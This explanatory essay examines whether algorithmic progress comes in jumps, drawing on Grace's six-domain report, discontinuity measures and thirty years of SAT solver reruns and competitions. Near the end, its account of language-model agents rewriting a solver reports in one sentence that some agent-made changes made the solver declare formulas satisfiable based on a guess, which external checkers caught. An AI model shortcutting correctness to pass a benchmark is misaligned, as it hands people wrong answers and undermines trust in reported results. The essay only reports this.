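# Do algorithms improve in jumps? Evidence from SAT solving, factoring and physics simulation

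## What it means for algorithmic progress to come in jumps

Computers solve most problems far faster than they did thirty years ago, because the machines are faster and the algorithms (the step-by-step methods that programs follow) are better, so a program today often needs fewer steps to reach the same answer. Processor speed is easy to measure, and for decades it rose along a fairly even curve, usually associated with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Improvements in algorithms are harder to see, but for a handful of problems researchers have measurements that go back decades. They can use these to check whether programs improve steadily or in bursts, and how the gain compares with the gain from faster machines.

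Katja Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, and that improvement formed a "relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Later writers have often repeated both findings, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how to compare two speed-ups and what would count as a departure from smoothness.

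### Two kinds of progress, and why they multiply

Algorithmic progress means that a better method or program solves the same problem with less computation, whereas hardware progress lets an unchanged program solve it sooner on a faster machine. The cleanest way to isolate algorithmic progress is a fixed-hardware comparison, which runs old and new programs on the same machine so that any difference comes from the programs.

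*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes a small example from SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The top, median and bottom programs from each yearly SAT Competition between 2016 and 2020 were all run on the same 400 formulas and the same hardware. The best programs of 2016, 2017 and 2018 performed about alike. Large improvements came in 2019 and 2020, and the median program of 2019 beat every earlier winner. Faster hardware cannot explain these improvements, because all 15 programs ran on the same machine. Each formula is called an instance, the 400 formulas form a benchmark set, and repeated measurements like these over the years make a series.

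New hardware can make a jump in algorithmic progress look larger than it was, as seems to have happened in chess. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, all of the gain in the top rating between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump around the end of 2008. Grace found that the association had just moved some programs to a computer with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. In the same update, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware showed a smaller jump at about that time. The difference roughly matched the 120 points that the average program on the Swedish list had gained. The new computer and the new program therefore each seem to have produced part of the jump, but this could not have been learned from the Swedish list alone.

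Even a fixed-hardware comparison does not perfectly separate algorithmic progress from hardware progress. Programmers write code to exploit new hardware features, and chip designers respond to what modern programs need, as Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) note in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*.

Speed-ups from hardware and algorithms multiply, so a machine that runs ten times faster and a program that needs a tenth of the steps together give a speed-up of 100. Hernandez and Brown (2020) make the same point about AI training in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. In a much-quoted case, computers came to solve a production-planning problem 43 million times faster over 15 years. *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (insideHPC, 2011) attributes a factor of about 1,000 to processors and about 43,000 to algorithms.

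Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so logarithms are the fair way to divide credit. The processors' factor of 1,000 is 3 powers of ten and the algorithms' factor of 43,000 is about 4.6, for a total of 7.6. The algorithms' share is therefore about one and a half times the processors' share, even though their factor is 43 times as large. The same applies to Grace's 50 to 100 percent. If machines have become 1,000 times faster, an algorithmic gain "half as large" is a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000, not 500. On a logarithmic chart, a program that improves by the same factor every year forms a straight line, and a burst of progress forms a step.

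### Growth rates

Some improvements make a program faster by a fixed factor. Others change its growth rate, meaning how quickly the work rises as the problem gets larger, so the gain depends on the problem's size. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) give the example of replacing a method that needs n steps for a problem of size n with one that needs only the base-2 logarithm of n. The gain is a factor of 2 at n = 4, 4 at n = 16 and about 50,000 at n = 1 million. For nearest-neighbour search, which means finding the stored item most similar to a given one, they calculate a gain of 15 times with 100 items and about 4 million times with 100 million items.

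Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace, for 113 kinds of problem, how fast the work required by the best known algorithm grows with the size of the problem. These growth rates improved in steps. One problem is to find the stretch of a list of n numbers with the largest sum. The first published method, in 1977, needed work proportional to n cubed. Within two years, better methods had reduced that to n squared and then to n times log n. A 1982 method reduced it to n, which is still the best known rate. Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth rise of hardware with the "large, but infrequent" improvements of algorithms. Leiserson and colleagues (2020), in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, expect that once chips stop shrinking, gains from software, algorithms and hardware design will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

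This contradicts Grace less than it seems to, because the two measure different things. Sherry and Thompson count an improvement only when it lowers the growth rate in the worst case, so every improvement is a step by definition and the tuning in between isn't counted. When they calculate rates, they also score a move from one exponentially growing method to another as zero, since large cases stay out of reach either way. The worst case of SAT still grows exponentially with every known method, so their measure would miss most of the practical progress in SAT solving. Grace mostly looked at working programs on actual problems, where tuning does count.

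### How big is a jump?

A jump is a gain between neighbouring points of a series that equals several years of progress at the earlier rate. Measuring the gain in years matters because a tenfold speed-up may be exceptional in one field and a few years' ordinary progress in another, so each gain has to be compared with the earlier progress in its own field.

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, developed such a measure for a survey of technologies from ships to explosives. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that has been rising by 2 units a year. The last measurement was 600, and five years later a new invention raises the quantity to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Only five years passed, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

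Programs usually improve by a factor each year and not by a fixed amount, so the calculation uses logarithms:

years of progress = log(new gain) / log(usual yearly gain)

If a program that has become 1.5 times faster every year becomes 10 times faster in a single year, it has made about 5.7 years of progress in one year (log 10 / log 1.5 ≈ 5.7). That puts it about 4.7 years ahead of its old trend. The same tenfold improvement would equal about 24 years of progress for a program that usually became 1.1 times faster each year, and about 3.3 years for one that usually doubled in speed.

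AI Impacts records a "discontinuity" only when an advance exceeds ten years of progress at the previous rate, and a large one only when it exceeds a hundred. Even the lower threshold is demanding for software. A program on a trend of 1.5 times a year would have to become about 86 times faster in one year to reach it. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over the long run, so ten years of progress is 500 points. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no discontinuity of that size in the Swedish ratings between 1984 and 2018, even in 2008, when ratings leapt. Someone using a chess program in 2008 might still reasonably have called that a jump. A threshold of several years therefore suits software better, and any count of jumps has to state its threshold.

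Because the rule subtracts the years that passed, a decade of standstill followed by a sudden catch-up to the old trend line does not count as a jump. The rule also depends on a judgement about what the old trend was. AI Impacts took the average rate between two points that a researcher chose, treated doubtful cases as exponential, and accepted a new, faster trend only from its third point onwards. The rule cannot measure jumps at the start of a series, because calculating a rate requires at least two earlier measurements.

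Progress is lumpy when a few jumps account for much of the total gain. Suppose two programs each become about a thousand times faster in ten years. One doubles in speed every year. The other becomes ten times faster in each of three years and doesn't improve in the other seven. Their average rates are nearly identical, so you can't tell from the average rate whether progress is lumpy.

### The choice of measure

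The same history can look smooth or jumpy depending on the measure. Suppose a program becomes exactly 1.5 times faster each year, so that a formula that takes it 6,000 seconds in the first year takes 4,000 in the second, 2,667 in the third and 1,778 in the fourth. Measured in running time, this progress is smooth. Now suppose a competition stops every program after 2,500 seconds and counts the formulas solved. The program fails to solve this formula for three years and solves it in the fourth. If the benchmark set contains many formulas of about that difficulty, the count jumps in the fourth year, even though the program sped up by the same factor as in other years. If the formulas instead range evenly from trivial to hopeless, the count rises by a similar number each year.

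Time limits also distort measurements in seconds. Hernandez and Brown discuss a series for integer programming (finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers) in which the tester stopped each run at 30,000 seconds and recorded that figure for any unfinished run. If an old program needed 3 million seconds and a new one needed 300, the new one would look 100 times faster instead of 10,000 times. The limit understates the times of old, weak programs most, so the measured overall speed-up is too small.

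They also observe that the series is smooth partly because it adds up many problems of varying difficulty. Each problem may fall suddenly, but they do not all fall in the same year, so the total declines gradually. A smooth total is therefore good evidence about what a user with a broad mix of problems will experience, but not about what will happen to one particular problem.

Progress in factoring, the task of splitting a large number into its prime factors, is usually measured by the number of digits in the largest number factored. Grace estimates that this record grew at a steady rate of about 5.5 digits a year, while the computing time spent on a record rose about ten-thousandfold. The steady growth reflects better methods, faster machines and much more machine time. Grace warns more generally that progress that slows by one measure always speeds up by some other, so claims of acceleration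 mean little without a stated measure.

### Which histories people write down

A selection effect is a bias that arises when some cases are more likely than others to end up in the record. Series that show fast progress are useful in slides and grant applications, and people cite them. In 2010 the US President's council of science advisers wrote that in many areas gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processors. Sherry and Thompson point out that the evidence for this came from "just a single example", linear solvers.

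Their own survey suggests how unrepresentative such an example can be. Around half of their 113 kinds of problem had seen little or no improvement, while 14 percent had seen transformative gains. The share that had improved faster than hardware was 18 percent for a thousand data items, 30 percent for a million and 43 percent for a billion. A lack of improvement doesn't necessarily mean that researchers failed. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) summarises later work which found that around half of the problems already have methods with the best possible growth rate, so that rate can't be improved further. Because the survey draws on textbooks, it is biased towards problems that textbook writers thought important, but the problems weren't chosen for their speed of progress.

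Grace acknowledged the bias in her own material. She advised readers to treat many of the estimates as "optimistic rather than representative", and to trust measurements planned in advance, such as competitions, more than retrospective surveys. She added that things that are easy to measure may improve faster than things that are not, particularly when developers use the measure to guide their work. A commenter in the online discussion of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* guessed that she had chosen the domains largely because their data were easiest to get, "so as to start under the streetlight".

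The bias can also make jumps look more common than they are. AI Impacts looked for technologies that people remembered as abrupt, so it offered its count only as a loose upper bound on how often discontinuities happen in similar trends.

### What Grace did and found

Grace wrote the report as a visiting researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. She expected that the most intelligent minds would one day be software, and that their intelligence might then improve as quickly as the underlying algorithms, so she looked to the history of ordinary algorithms for clues about the likely pace. She was particularly interested in the size of jumps, because it bears on how abrupt the transition to software minds might be and whether a small group could get ahead of everyone else and stay there.

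The six domains were SAT solving, game playing (chess and Go), factoring, physics simulation, operations research (mainly integer programming) and machine learning. She called the work "a collection of first glances". She mostly gathered competition results, rating lists, lecture slides and published records, and did not run the programs herself. Where nobody had separated software gains from hardware gains, she estimated what faster machines would have contributed and credited the rest to software. She had little data on how many people worked on each problem, and assumed the number stayed roughly stable over short periods.

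The range of 50 to 100 percent summarizes very uneven evidence. The games support it best. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades, and Go programs about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year for three decades. Hardware seemed to explain around half of the progress in both, though she called the chess estimates very noisy. Hardware and algorithms also contributed about equally to physics simulations, but she suspected that the examples had been picked to display progress. For factoring, she could not tell how much of the progress came from hardware. SAT solvers needed about 10 percent less time each year, which is under a third of the hardware gain if machines double in speed every two years. Some integer programming solvers doubled in speed every year, about twice the hardware gain. Machine learning allowed no such comparison, and its gains in percentage accuracy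 diminished steeply. The range is best taken as a rough middle, since SAT solving falls well below it and some integer programming well above it.

AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated "with low confidence" the estimate that algorithmic progress is on a par with hardware progress, and noted that nobody there had examined the question recently. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) draws on more studies and gives the same estimate overall, but stresses that some domains stagnate while others improve quickly.

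Grace's conclusion that algorithms improve smoothly is more qualified than its many quotations suggest. She wrote that gains in particular years "can vary substantially", though they were rarely zero. Progress in chess, Go and factoring looked fairly consistent over spans of a few years, but nearly all the progress in her chess data after 2006 came in one leap. Some releases of an integer programming solver brought more than five times as much progress as others. She judged the physics data ambiguous about jumps. In SAT solving, some formulas took almost as long to solve as they had two years before, while others took a tiny fraction of the time. From the three competitions she analysed, she could not tell whether solving times improved steadily for certain formulas or now and then for every formula. All of this is compatible with smoothness "on the scale of years" if the scale is long enough.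 One of the next steps she suggested was to obtain the historical programs and run them on modern machines.

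## SAT solving: the winners of thirty years run on the same machines

A group of SAT researchers later did such a rerun for the winners of the SAT Competition, a contest between SAT solvers (programs that decide SAT) held in most years since 2002. Their results show when the large improvements came. The techniques in the winning programs are well documented, so we can ask which idea lay behind each one.

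### What a solver has to do

A SAT formula consists of variables, each of which can be true or false, and clauses. A clause lists alternatives, and at least one of them has to hold. Take two variables, a and b, and three clauses:

- a or b
- (not a) or b
- a or (not b)

Making both variables true satisfies all three clauses, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding a fourth clause, "(not a) or (not b)", makes it unsatisfiable, because each of the four combinations of values then violates one clause. An entry in a clause, such as "a" or "not b", is called a literal.

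Many practical questions fit this form. An engineer who wants to know whether two circuits always give the same output can write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some input makes them differ. A satisfying choice of values reveals a bug, and a proof of unsatisfiability shows that the circuits always agree. Solvers are also used in software verification, scheduling and cryptography.

A formula with n variables has 2^n combinations of true and false values, but real formulas are often far from the worst case, and their size is a poor guide to their difficulty. Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, ran the solver MiniSat on 20 formulas from hash-table verification, averaging 11.7 million variables. It solved all of them, in about 92 seconds each. On 20 formulas about assigning a program's data to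 processor registers, averaging 381 variables, it solved three within 5,000 seconds each.

### Guessing and propagating

The oldest method in this history is DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed it around 1960. The solver guesses a value for one variable and then looks for clauses in which every literal but one has become false. The remaining literal must be true, and setting it may leave other clauses with only one possibility, so the solver repeats this step, called unit propagation. If every literal in a clause becomes false, there is a conflict, and the solver undoes its latest guess and tries the opposite value. If both values fail, it goes back one guess further.

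On the four-clause formula above, DPLL might start by guessing that a is true. The second clause then forces b to be true and the fourth forces it to be false, which is a conflict. If a is false, the first clause forces b to be true and the third forces it to be false. Both values of a fail, so the formula is unsatisfiable, and the solver never had to guess b. Boehm1, the winner of the first competition in 1992, worked this way.

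### Learning from conflicts

DPLL keeps no record of why a guess failed. Suppose a large formula contains these two clauses:

- (not a) or (not x) or y
- (not a) or (not x) or (not y)

The solver guesses that a is true, then guesses values for c and d, which don't appear in these clauses, and then guesses that x is true. The first clause forces y to be true and the second forces it to be false. DPLL sets x to false and continues. Whenever it later changes c or d, it may guess again that x is true and run into the same conflict. With two irrelevant variables, this can happen four times, and with twenty, about a million times.

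Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, prevents the repetition. After a conflict, the solver traces the forced values back to their causes. Here y must be true or false, and in each case one of the two clauses leaves only "(not a) or (not x)". Combining two clauses this way is called resolution. The solver adds the result to the formula as a learned clause, which never changes the answer because it follows from the original clauses. If the conflict comes at the end of a longer chain of forced values, the solver repeats the combination backwards along the chain.

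The learned clause also determines how far back the solver goes. It contains only a and x, so c and d played no part in the conflict. The solver drops its guesses for c and d and returns to the point just after it guessed a, a step called backjumping. The new clause then immediately forces x to be false. If a conflict arises when no guesses remain, the formula is unsatisfiable.

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced clause learning in their solver GRASP in 1996. A solver can learn an enormous number of clauses, however, and has to check them during propagation. Chaff, which Sharad Malik's group published in 2001, made this checking much faster with watched literals. For each clause, the solver watches two literals that are not false. As long as neither becomes false, the clause can't force anything, so the solver can ignore changes to the other literals, even if there are 98 of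 them. When a watched literal becomes false, the solver looks for a replacement in the same clause, and if there is none, the other watched literal must be true. Backjumping requires no changes to the watched literals, since undoing a value never makes a literal false.

Chaff also changed how the solver picks its next guess. GRASP looked for the guess that would satisfy the most clauses, which required a lot of counting at every step. In Chaff's activity-based branching, a variable's score rises when the variable appears in a newly learned clause, and all scores decay over time. The solver guesses the variable with the highest score, so the search stays close to the latest conflicts.

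Later solvers refined these parts. BerkMin also raised the scores of variables that helped derive a learned clause but did not appear in it, and MiniSat removed redundant literals from learned clauses. Solvers also began to restart often, dropping all their guesses but keeping their learned clauses. RSat made restarts more useful by remembering each variable's last value and trying it first, a technique called phase saving. Glucose, by Gilles Audemard and Laurent Simon, improved the choice of which learned clauses to keep in memory by preferring those whose literals depend on few separate guesses.

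### Rewriting the formula

The other big group of techniques changes the formula itself. In variable elimination, the solver removes a variable by combining every clause that contains x with every clause that contains "not x". Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, give an example with five clauses:

- (not x) or a
- (not x) or b
- (not x) or c
- x or (not a) or (not b)
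- x or d

Combining them in pairs gives six clauses, but two of these are always true because they contain both a literal and its opposite. Four clauses without x remain: "a or d", "b or d", "c or d" and "c or (not a) or (not b)". The solver makes the replacement only if the number of clauses doesn't grow. SatELite did this before the search began, which is called preprocessing. PrecoSAT, the 2009 winner, used inprocessing, which means it interrupted its search to simplify the formula again, including the clauses it had learned by then.

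Bounded variable addition does the opposite, adding a variable to reduce the number of clauses. If a, b and c each appear in one clause with d and in another with e, a new variable x lets the solver replace those six clauses with five: "(not x) or a", "(not x) or b", "(not x) or c", "x or d" and "x or e". Larger patterns save more clauses. The simplest way to state that at most one of 100 variables is true takes 4,950 clauses, one for each pair, and bounded variable addition can greatly reduce that number.

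Every clause that CDCL learns comes from resolution, and for some formulas any proof by resolution alone grows exponentially. The standard example is the question of whether n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. If the solver may introduce new variables, a short proof exists. On such formulas, new variables can therefore change the growth rate of the proof as well as save space, while most of the refinements described so far save a roughly constant factor.

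### Reviving the old programs

Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, collected the competition winners from 2002 to 2022, together with Boehm1, GRASP and Chaff. Many web pages were gone or had dead links, and some developers had to search their old computers for copies. For some programs, including BerkMin, the group had only the compiled version. Most of the others would not compile with modern tools, and several contained fixed limits that had been large enough when the programs were written. Boehm1, for example, could not read formulas with more than 1,000 variables. Some programs silently cut off long clauses, which could cause wrong answers. The group's patches came to 9,758 lines.

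They then ran every program on the same cluster of 2.1 GHz Intel processors from 2016, with 127 GB of memory and a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. The slides of the 2024 talk give the limit as 500 seconds, which must be a mistake, because their plots run to 5,000 and the 2017 winner averaged 619 seconds on the formulas it solved in the largest experiment.

In 2023 the group used 2,000 formulas from six competitions. The 2024 talk added the 5,355 formulas that the competition had collected from earlier contests for its 2022 anniversary. The table gives the results on this larger set. "Change" compares each program with the best earlier one. The table leaves out winners that solved fewer formulas than an earlier program, except for four discussed below.

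| Year | Program | Solved of 5,355 | Change | New or notable technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Boehm1 | 831 | | DPLL |
| 1995 | Posit | 865 | +34 | DPLL |
| 1997 | GRASP | 795 | −70 | clause learning, backjumping |
| 2001 | Chaff | 1,715 | +850 | watched literals, activity-based branching |
| 2003 | BerkMin | 2,142 | +427 | better activity scores |
| 2005 | SatELite-GTI | 2,598 | +456 | variable elimination before a MiniSat search |
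| 2006 | MiniSat | 2,700 | +102 | later version of MiniSat |
| 2007 | RSat | 2,568 | −132 | phase saving, rapid restarts |
| 2008 | MiniSat | 3,027 | +327 | search and preprocessing in one program |
| 2010 | CryptoMiniSat | 3,181 | +154 | inprocessing |
| 2011 | Glucose | 3,214 | +33 | better choice of clauses to keep |
| 2013 | Lingeling | 3,347 | +133 | more inprocessing |
| 2014 | Lingeling | 3,470 | +123 | more inprocessing |
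| 2016 | MapleCOMSPS | 3,570 | +100 | separate modes for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas |
| 2017 | Maple-LCM | 3,636 | +66 | simplification of learned clauses |
| 2018 | Maple-LCM-CB | 3,640 | +4 | shorter steps back after some conflicts |
| 2019 | Maple-LCM-DL | 3,703 | +63 | removal of duplicate learned clauses |
| 2020 | Kissat | 3,886 | +183 | local search, target phases |
| 2021 | Kissat-MAB | 3,953 | +67 | more stable branching |
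| 2022 | Kissat-MAB-HyWalk | 3,930 | −23 | random walks |
| 2023 | SBVA-CaDiCaL | 3,906 | −47 | bounded variable addition |

### The large steps and their causes

The total rose by 3,088 formulas between Posit and the 2021 winner. Progress was uneven, with Chaff, SatELite-GTI, BerkMin and MiniSat 2008 accounting for two-thirds of the rise. Chaff's jump is the clearest, because programs had hardly improved in the years before it. From 2001 to 2008 the best result rose by about 187 formulas a year, so BerkMin's gain of 427 in two years was only slightly faster than usual. From 2008 to 2021 the average gain fell to about 71 a year. Kissat's gain of 183 in 2020 was a modest jump, equal to almost four years of progress at the rate of 2014 to 2019.

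A count of solved formulas probably exaggerates the slowdown, since the formulas left for each new solver are those its predecessors could not solve. Chaff still made the largest percentage reduction in the number of unsolved formulas, at 19 percent, followed by SatELite-GTI at 14. BerkMin, MiniSat 2008 and Kissat each reduced the number by 11 or 12 percent, although Kissat's gain in solved formulas was less than half of BerkMin's.

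Biere and colleagues left the causes of the jumps to future work, but their results complicate the idea that each jump came from a single new technique. GRASP had clause learning and backjumping, yet it solved fewer formulas than Boehm1, which had neither. The big jump came only when Chaff made propagation over the learned clauses fast. GRASP is perhaps at a disadvantage on formulas far larger than those of its time, but so is Boehm1.

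Most of the improvement between 2003 and 2005 seems to come from MiniSat's search, although preprocessing gets the credit. SatELite-GTI, which won the 2005 competition by a wide margin, combined the SatELite preprocessor with a MiniSat search, and MiniSat also competed separately that year. In the reruns on the 2022 competition's formulas, BerkMin solved 77, MiniSat 135 and SatELite-GTI 148. On the 2023 formulas, BerkMin solved 62, while MiniSat and SatELite-GTI each solved 110. The version of MiniSat inside SatELite-GTI may have differed from the separate entry. RSat solved fewer formulas than the previous winner, but later solvers all adopted its phase saving. The year in which a program wins is therefore only a rough guide to when its ideas improved solvers.

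The split between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas is better evidence of what the newer techniques did. Between MiniSat 2008 and Lingeling 2014 the total rose by 443, of which 422 were unsatisfiable formulas. This was the period of inprocessing and better selection of learned clauses, which both help a solver find a proof. From 2014 to 2021 the total rose by 483, of which 394 were satisfiable.

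In 2016 MapleCOMSPS began to alternate between a mode with few restarts, which suits satisfiable formulas, and a mode with many, which suits unsatisfiable ones. It solved 119 more satisfiable formulas than Lingeling had and 19 fewer unsatisfiable ones. In 2020 Kissat added two techniques that also help find solutions. Local search starts from a complete set of values and flips them one at a time to reduce the number of violated clauses. Target phases steer the search back towards the largest conflict-free set of values found so far. Of the 183 additional formulas Kissat solved, 153 were satisfiable.

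Running times also suggest that solvers form generations. Biere and colleagues compared the running times of each pair of solvers on the 2,000 formulas of the first experiment and used a clustering method to group similar solvers. The groups closely followed release dates. The main divisions came when preprocessing arrived and in 2016, with a smaller one when inprocessing began.

### "No major performance breakthrough"

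The Museum grew out of a dispute over whether SAT solvers were still getting much faster. In an invited talk in 2019, Marques-Silva argued that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in nearly two decades, and Sakallah made the same argument at a seminar in 2023. Both men had built GRASP, an earlier breakthrough. Biere and his co-authors set out to show that solvers were "getting faster and faster".

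The quoted sentence does not define "breakthrough". GRASP and Chaff appeared about two decades before 2019, so the word most naturally means a change on the scale of the move from DPLL to CDCL. Biere's group instead looks for a visible gap between the curves of successive winners on the same formulas. By that standard they find jumps every three to five years, which the 2024 talk calls "quantum leaps".

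The table gives some support to both sides. After BerkMin in 2003, the number of solved formulas rose from 2,142 to 3,953, which is hard to call stagnation. But no later program came close to doubling the previous best, as Chaff did, and every winner since then has kept clause learning as its core. In 2023, Biere and colleagues concluded that they had disproved the view that there was no "major progress". That view differs slightly from the one they quote at the start, because progress can be large without a breakthrough.

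The sides also differ over which uses count. The competition gives a solver one formula at a time, but many applications use incremental solving, in which the solver gets a long series of closely related formulas, each adding a few clauses to the last. Marques-Silva, Stepan Kochemazov and Alexey Ignatiev compared MiniSat with the winners of 2016 to 2020 in this setting, using MaxSAT problems, where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The new solvers brought no improvement except on two families of formulas. Bruno Dutertre did find improvements over MiniSat on formulas from hardware and software verification, but his ranking of the solvers didn't match the competition's. The second-best solver in his test had finished seventh in the competition.

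The reason lies partly in variable elimination. If a solver has eliminated x and the next question adds a clause that contains x, the clauses it removed matter again. *CaDiCaL 2.0* reports that developers long thought incremental solving could not use preprocessing and inprocessing for this reason, although these techniques produced much of the progress in the competition. The solver CaDiCaL keeps the removed clauses and restores only those that a new question needs. It has begun to replace MiniSat for incremental solving, and in one such task it beat MiniSat by a wide margin. The critics therefore had a point about the programs available to many users, but a later technique has partly answered it.

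Biere and his co-authors name two weaknesses of their own study. All of them organise the competition or take part in it, so they have an interest in showing that its winners improve. Developers also tune new solvers on the formulas of past competitions, which gives newer programs an advantage on old sets. The study addresses this second weakness with the reruns on recent formulas, on which none of the solvers, including the latest winner, had been tuned. Laurent Simon, who co-founded the modern competition, had also worried that recent methods of choosing formulas favour recent solvers. Biere and his co-authors found the same progress on the 2011 set, which the organisers had chosen by older methods.

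### How the formulas and the baseline make a jump

Tests on formulas that are too easy understate progress. On 324 formulas from the 2004 competition, Glucose 2011 solved 246 and the 2021 winner solved 264, a gain of 18. All but one of the winners from 2016 onwards solved exactly 81 satisfiable formulas, so this part of the set was no longer useful for comparing them. On 400 formulas from 2022, Glucose 2011 solved 191 and the 2021 winner solved 284, a gain of 93.

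The 2023 competition is the clearest example of a jump that depends on which solvers and formulas are compared. In Biere and colleagues' rerun, the winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, solved 285 of that year's 400 formulas, while the 2022 winner solved 232. But the 2019 version of CaDiCaL, which did not win in its own year, solved 256, so the gain from that version was 29 formulas in four years. On the 2022 formulas, SBVA-CaDiCaL solved 272, fewer than the winners of 2020 (276), 2021 (284) and 2022 (281).

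The winning program combined CaDiCaL with bounded variable addition, a technique that Norbert Manthey, Marijn Heule and Biere published in 2012. In 2023 Andrew Haberlandt, Harrison Green and Heule improved it with a better rule for choosing between equally good replacements. The technique works well on tightly structured puzzles such as the pigeon problem, and the 2023 set contained many of these. Participants have to submit formulas of their own, and the 2024 talk raises the question of whether many teams had submitted the same kind of benchmark. *The Results of SAT Competition 2023* (Balyo, Heule and colleagues, 2023) notes that the winner's own submissions did not affect its victory, but similar formulas from other teams could still have done so.

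The baseline matters for Kissat as well. Its gain of 183 formulas in 2020 is measured against the official winner of 2019. CaDiCaL solved the most formulas that year but lost because the ranking also rewards speed. It already had local search and target phases, and it solved 3,784 formulas on the anniversary set. Kissat's gain over CaDiCaL is 102 formulas, because part of the improvement was already in CaDiCaL a year earlier.

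### The competitions of 2024 to 2026

The winners' results can't continue the series, because the formulas change each year. The official counts were 284 in 2023, 306 in 2024, 327 in 2025 and 276 in 2026, but they don't show that solvers improved for two years and then got worse. The 2025 organisers also moved the main track to a new cluster, which gave programs 30 GB of memory instead of 128 GB. The winner's margin over the runner-up in the same year is a little more informative. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new version of Kissat solved 306 formulas and the next program, a descendant of an earlier Kissat, solved 290.

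A version of Kissat from about that time was also rerun, and Biere and colleagues presented the results at the talk in May 2024. This version solved 301 of the 2022 formulas, compared with 284 for the best earlier program, and 290 of the 2023 formulas, five more than SBVA-CaDiCaL. Unlike the 2023 winner, it improved on earlier programs on both sets.

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that AE-Kissat-MAB won and solved 327 formulas, six more than a version of Kissat from Biere's group. AE-Kissat-MAB solved 173 satisfiable formulas to the Kissat version's 163, but four fewer unsatisfiable ones. The official ranking uses the PAR-2 score, which is the average running time with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit. On the satisfiable formulas, AE-Kissat-MAB scored about 716 seconds and the Kissat version about 1,397.

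*Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026) reports that satsuma-iter+kissat won the 2026 main track by solving 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. SAtRes is a research group in Karlsruhe that competed in the other tracks. Satsuma is a symmetry breaker, a tool that finds interchangeable parts of a problem. In the pigeon problem, swapping two pigeons gives an equivalent arrangement, but a solver that rules out one arrangement still has to rule out all its equivalents. Satsuma adds clauses that permit only one arrangement from each equivalent group, and Kissat then searches the smaller space. A combination of Satsuma and Kissat also entered in 2025 but didn't place in the top three. As in 2023, the winning addition rewrote the formula before an existing solver ran. Without a rerun on older formulas, it is impossible to tell how much of the win was due to the 2026 benchmark set.

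The other 2026 tracks show how hard the remaining formulas are. With up to 1,000 seconds per formula on 32 processor cores, the winner solved 300. With up to 200 seconds per formula on 800 cores, the only qualified entrant solved 301. The 800-core run could use 32 times as much processor time per formula as the main track allows, but it solved only 25 more formulas than satsuma-iter+kissat.

### Solvers rewritten by language models

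Since about 2024, researchers have also tried to improve solvers with large language models, AI systems that write text and code. Sun, Ye and colleagues found in *AutoSAT* that the models could not write a competitive solver from scratch, mainly because they could handle only a limited amount of text at once. So the researchers gave the models a small existing solver and asked for better rules for decisions such as branching and restarting. The result beat MiniSat and its tuned versions on 12 of 19 data sets, and the much stronger Kissat on four.

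Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote a solver in separate modules so that a model could change one of seven functions without breaking the rest. Their method had the best PAR-2 score on 8 of 11 data sets, even against tuned versions of Kissat and CaDiCaL. It solved 18 of 20 register-allocation formulas, while tuned Kissat solved 8. But it produces a separate specialist for each data set, which is much easier than producing one solver that does well on a mixed competition set.

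SATLUTION aimed at that harder goal. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, let language-model agents (models that can edit files and run programs) work on a solver's entire code, tens of thousands of lines. They gave the agents five solvers from the 2024 competition, including that year's winner. In each cycle one Claude model planned a change and another wrote the code. The new program had to compile and handle 115 small formulas correctly, then pass a stricter test on past competition formulas. A checker confirmed the solution to each satisfiable formula, and an external program verified the solver's proof for each unsatisfiable one. The SAT Competition also requires such proofs, according to its *Output Format* for 2026.

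Programs that passed ran on all 400 formulas of the 2024 competition, spread over 800 machines, which took about an hour. The agents received the results and began the next cycle. They also updated a set of rules about past mistakes, which the researchers had started by hand. In a trial without the researchers' initial rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed and 8 produced much slower solvers. Some of the changes made the solver declare formulas satisfiable based on a guess.

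The program improved quickly in the first five to ten cycles, when the agents combined strengths of the five original solvers, and more slowly afterwards. By about cycle 50 it outperformed the 2025 competition winner on the 2024 formulas, and the run ended after 70 cycles. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as smooth, but in a series with one point a year the entire run would appear as a single step.

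The most important test used the 2025 formulas, which the agents had not seen. The three best SATLUTION solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of them, while the official winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. The researchers ran all the solvers on their own machines under the same conditions, so hardware can't explain the lead of 13. The official programs did somewhat better there than in the competition, where they solved 327 and 321. If the team picked its three best programs by their 2025 results, the lead is somewhat inflated. The gain over the best human competitor is about 4 percent, similar to Kissat's lead over its nearest rival in 2024.

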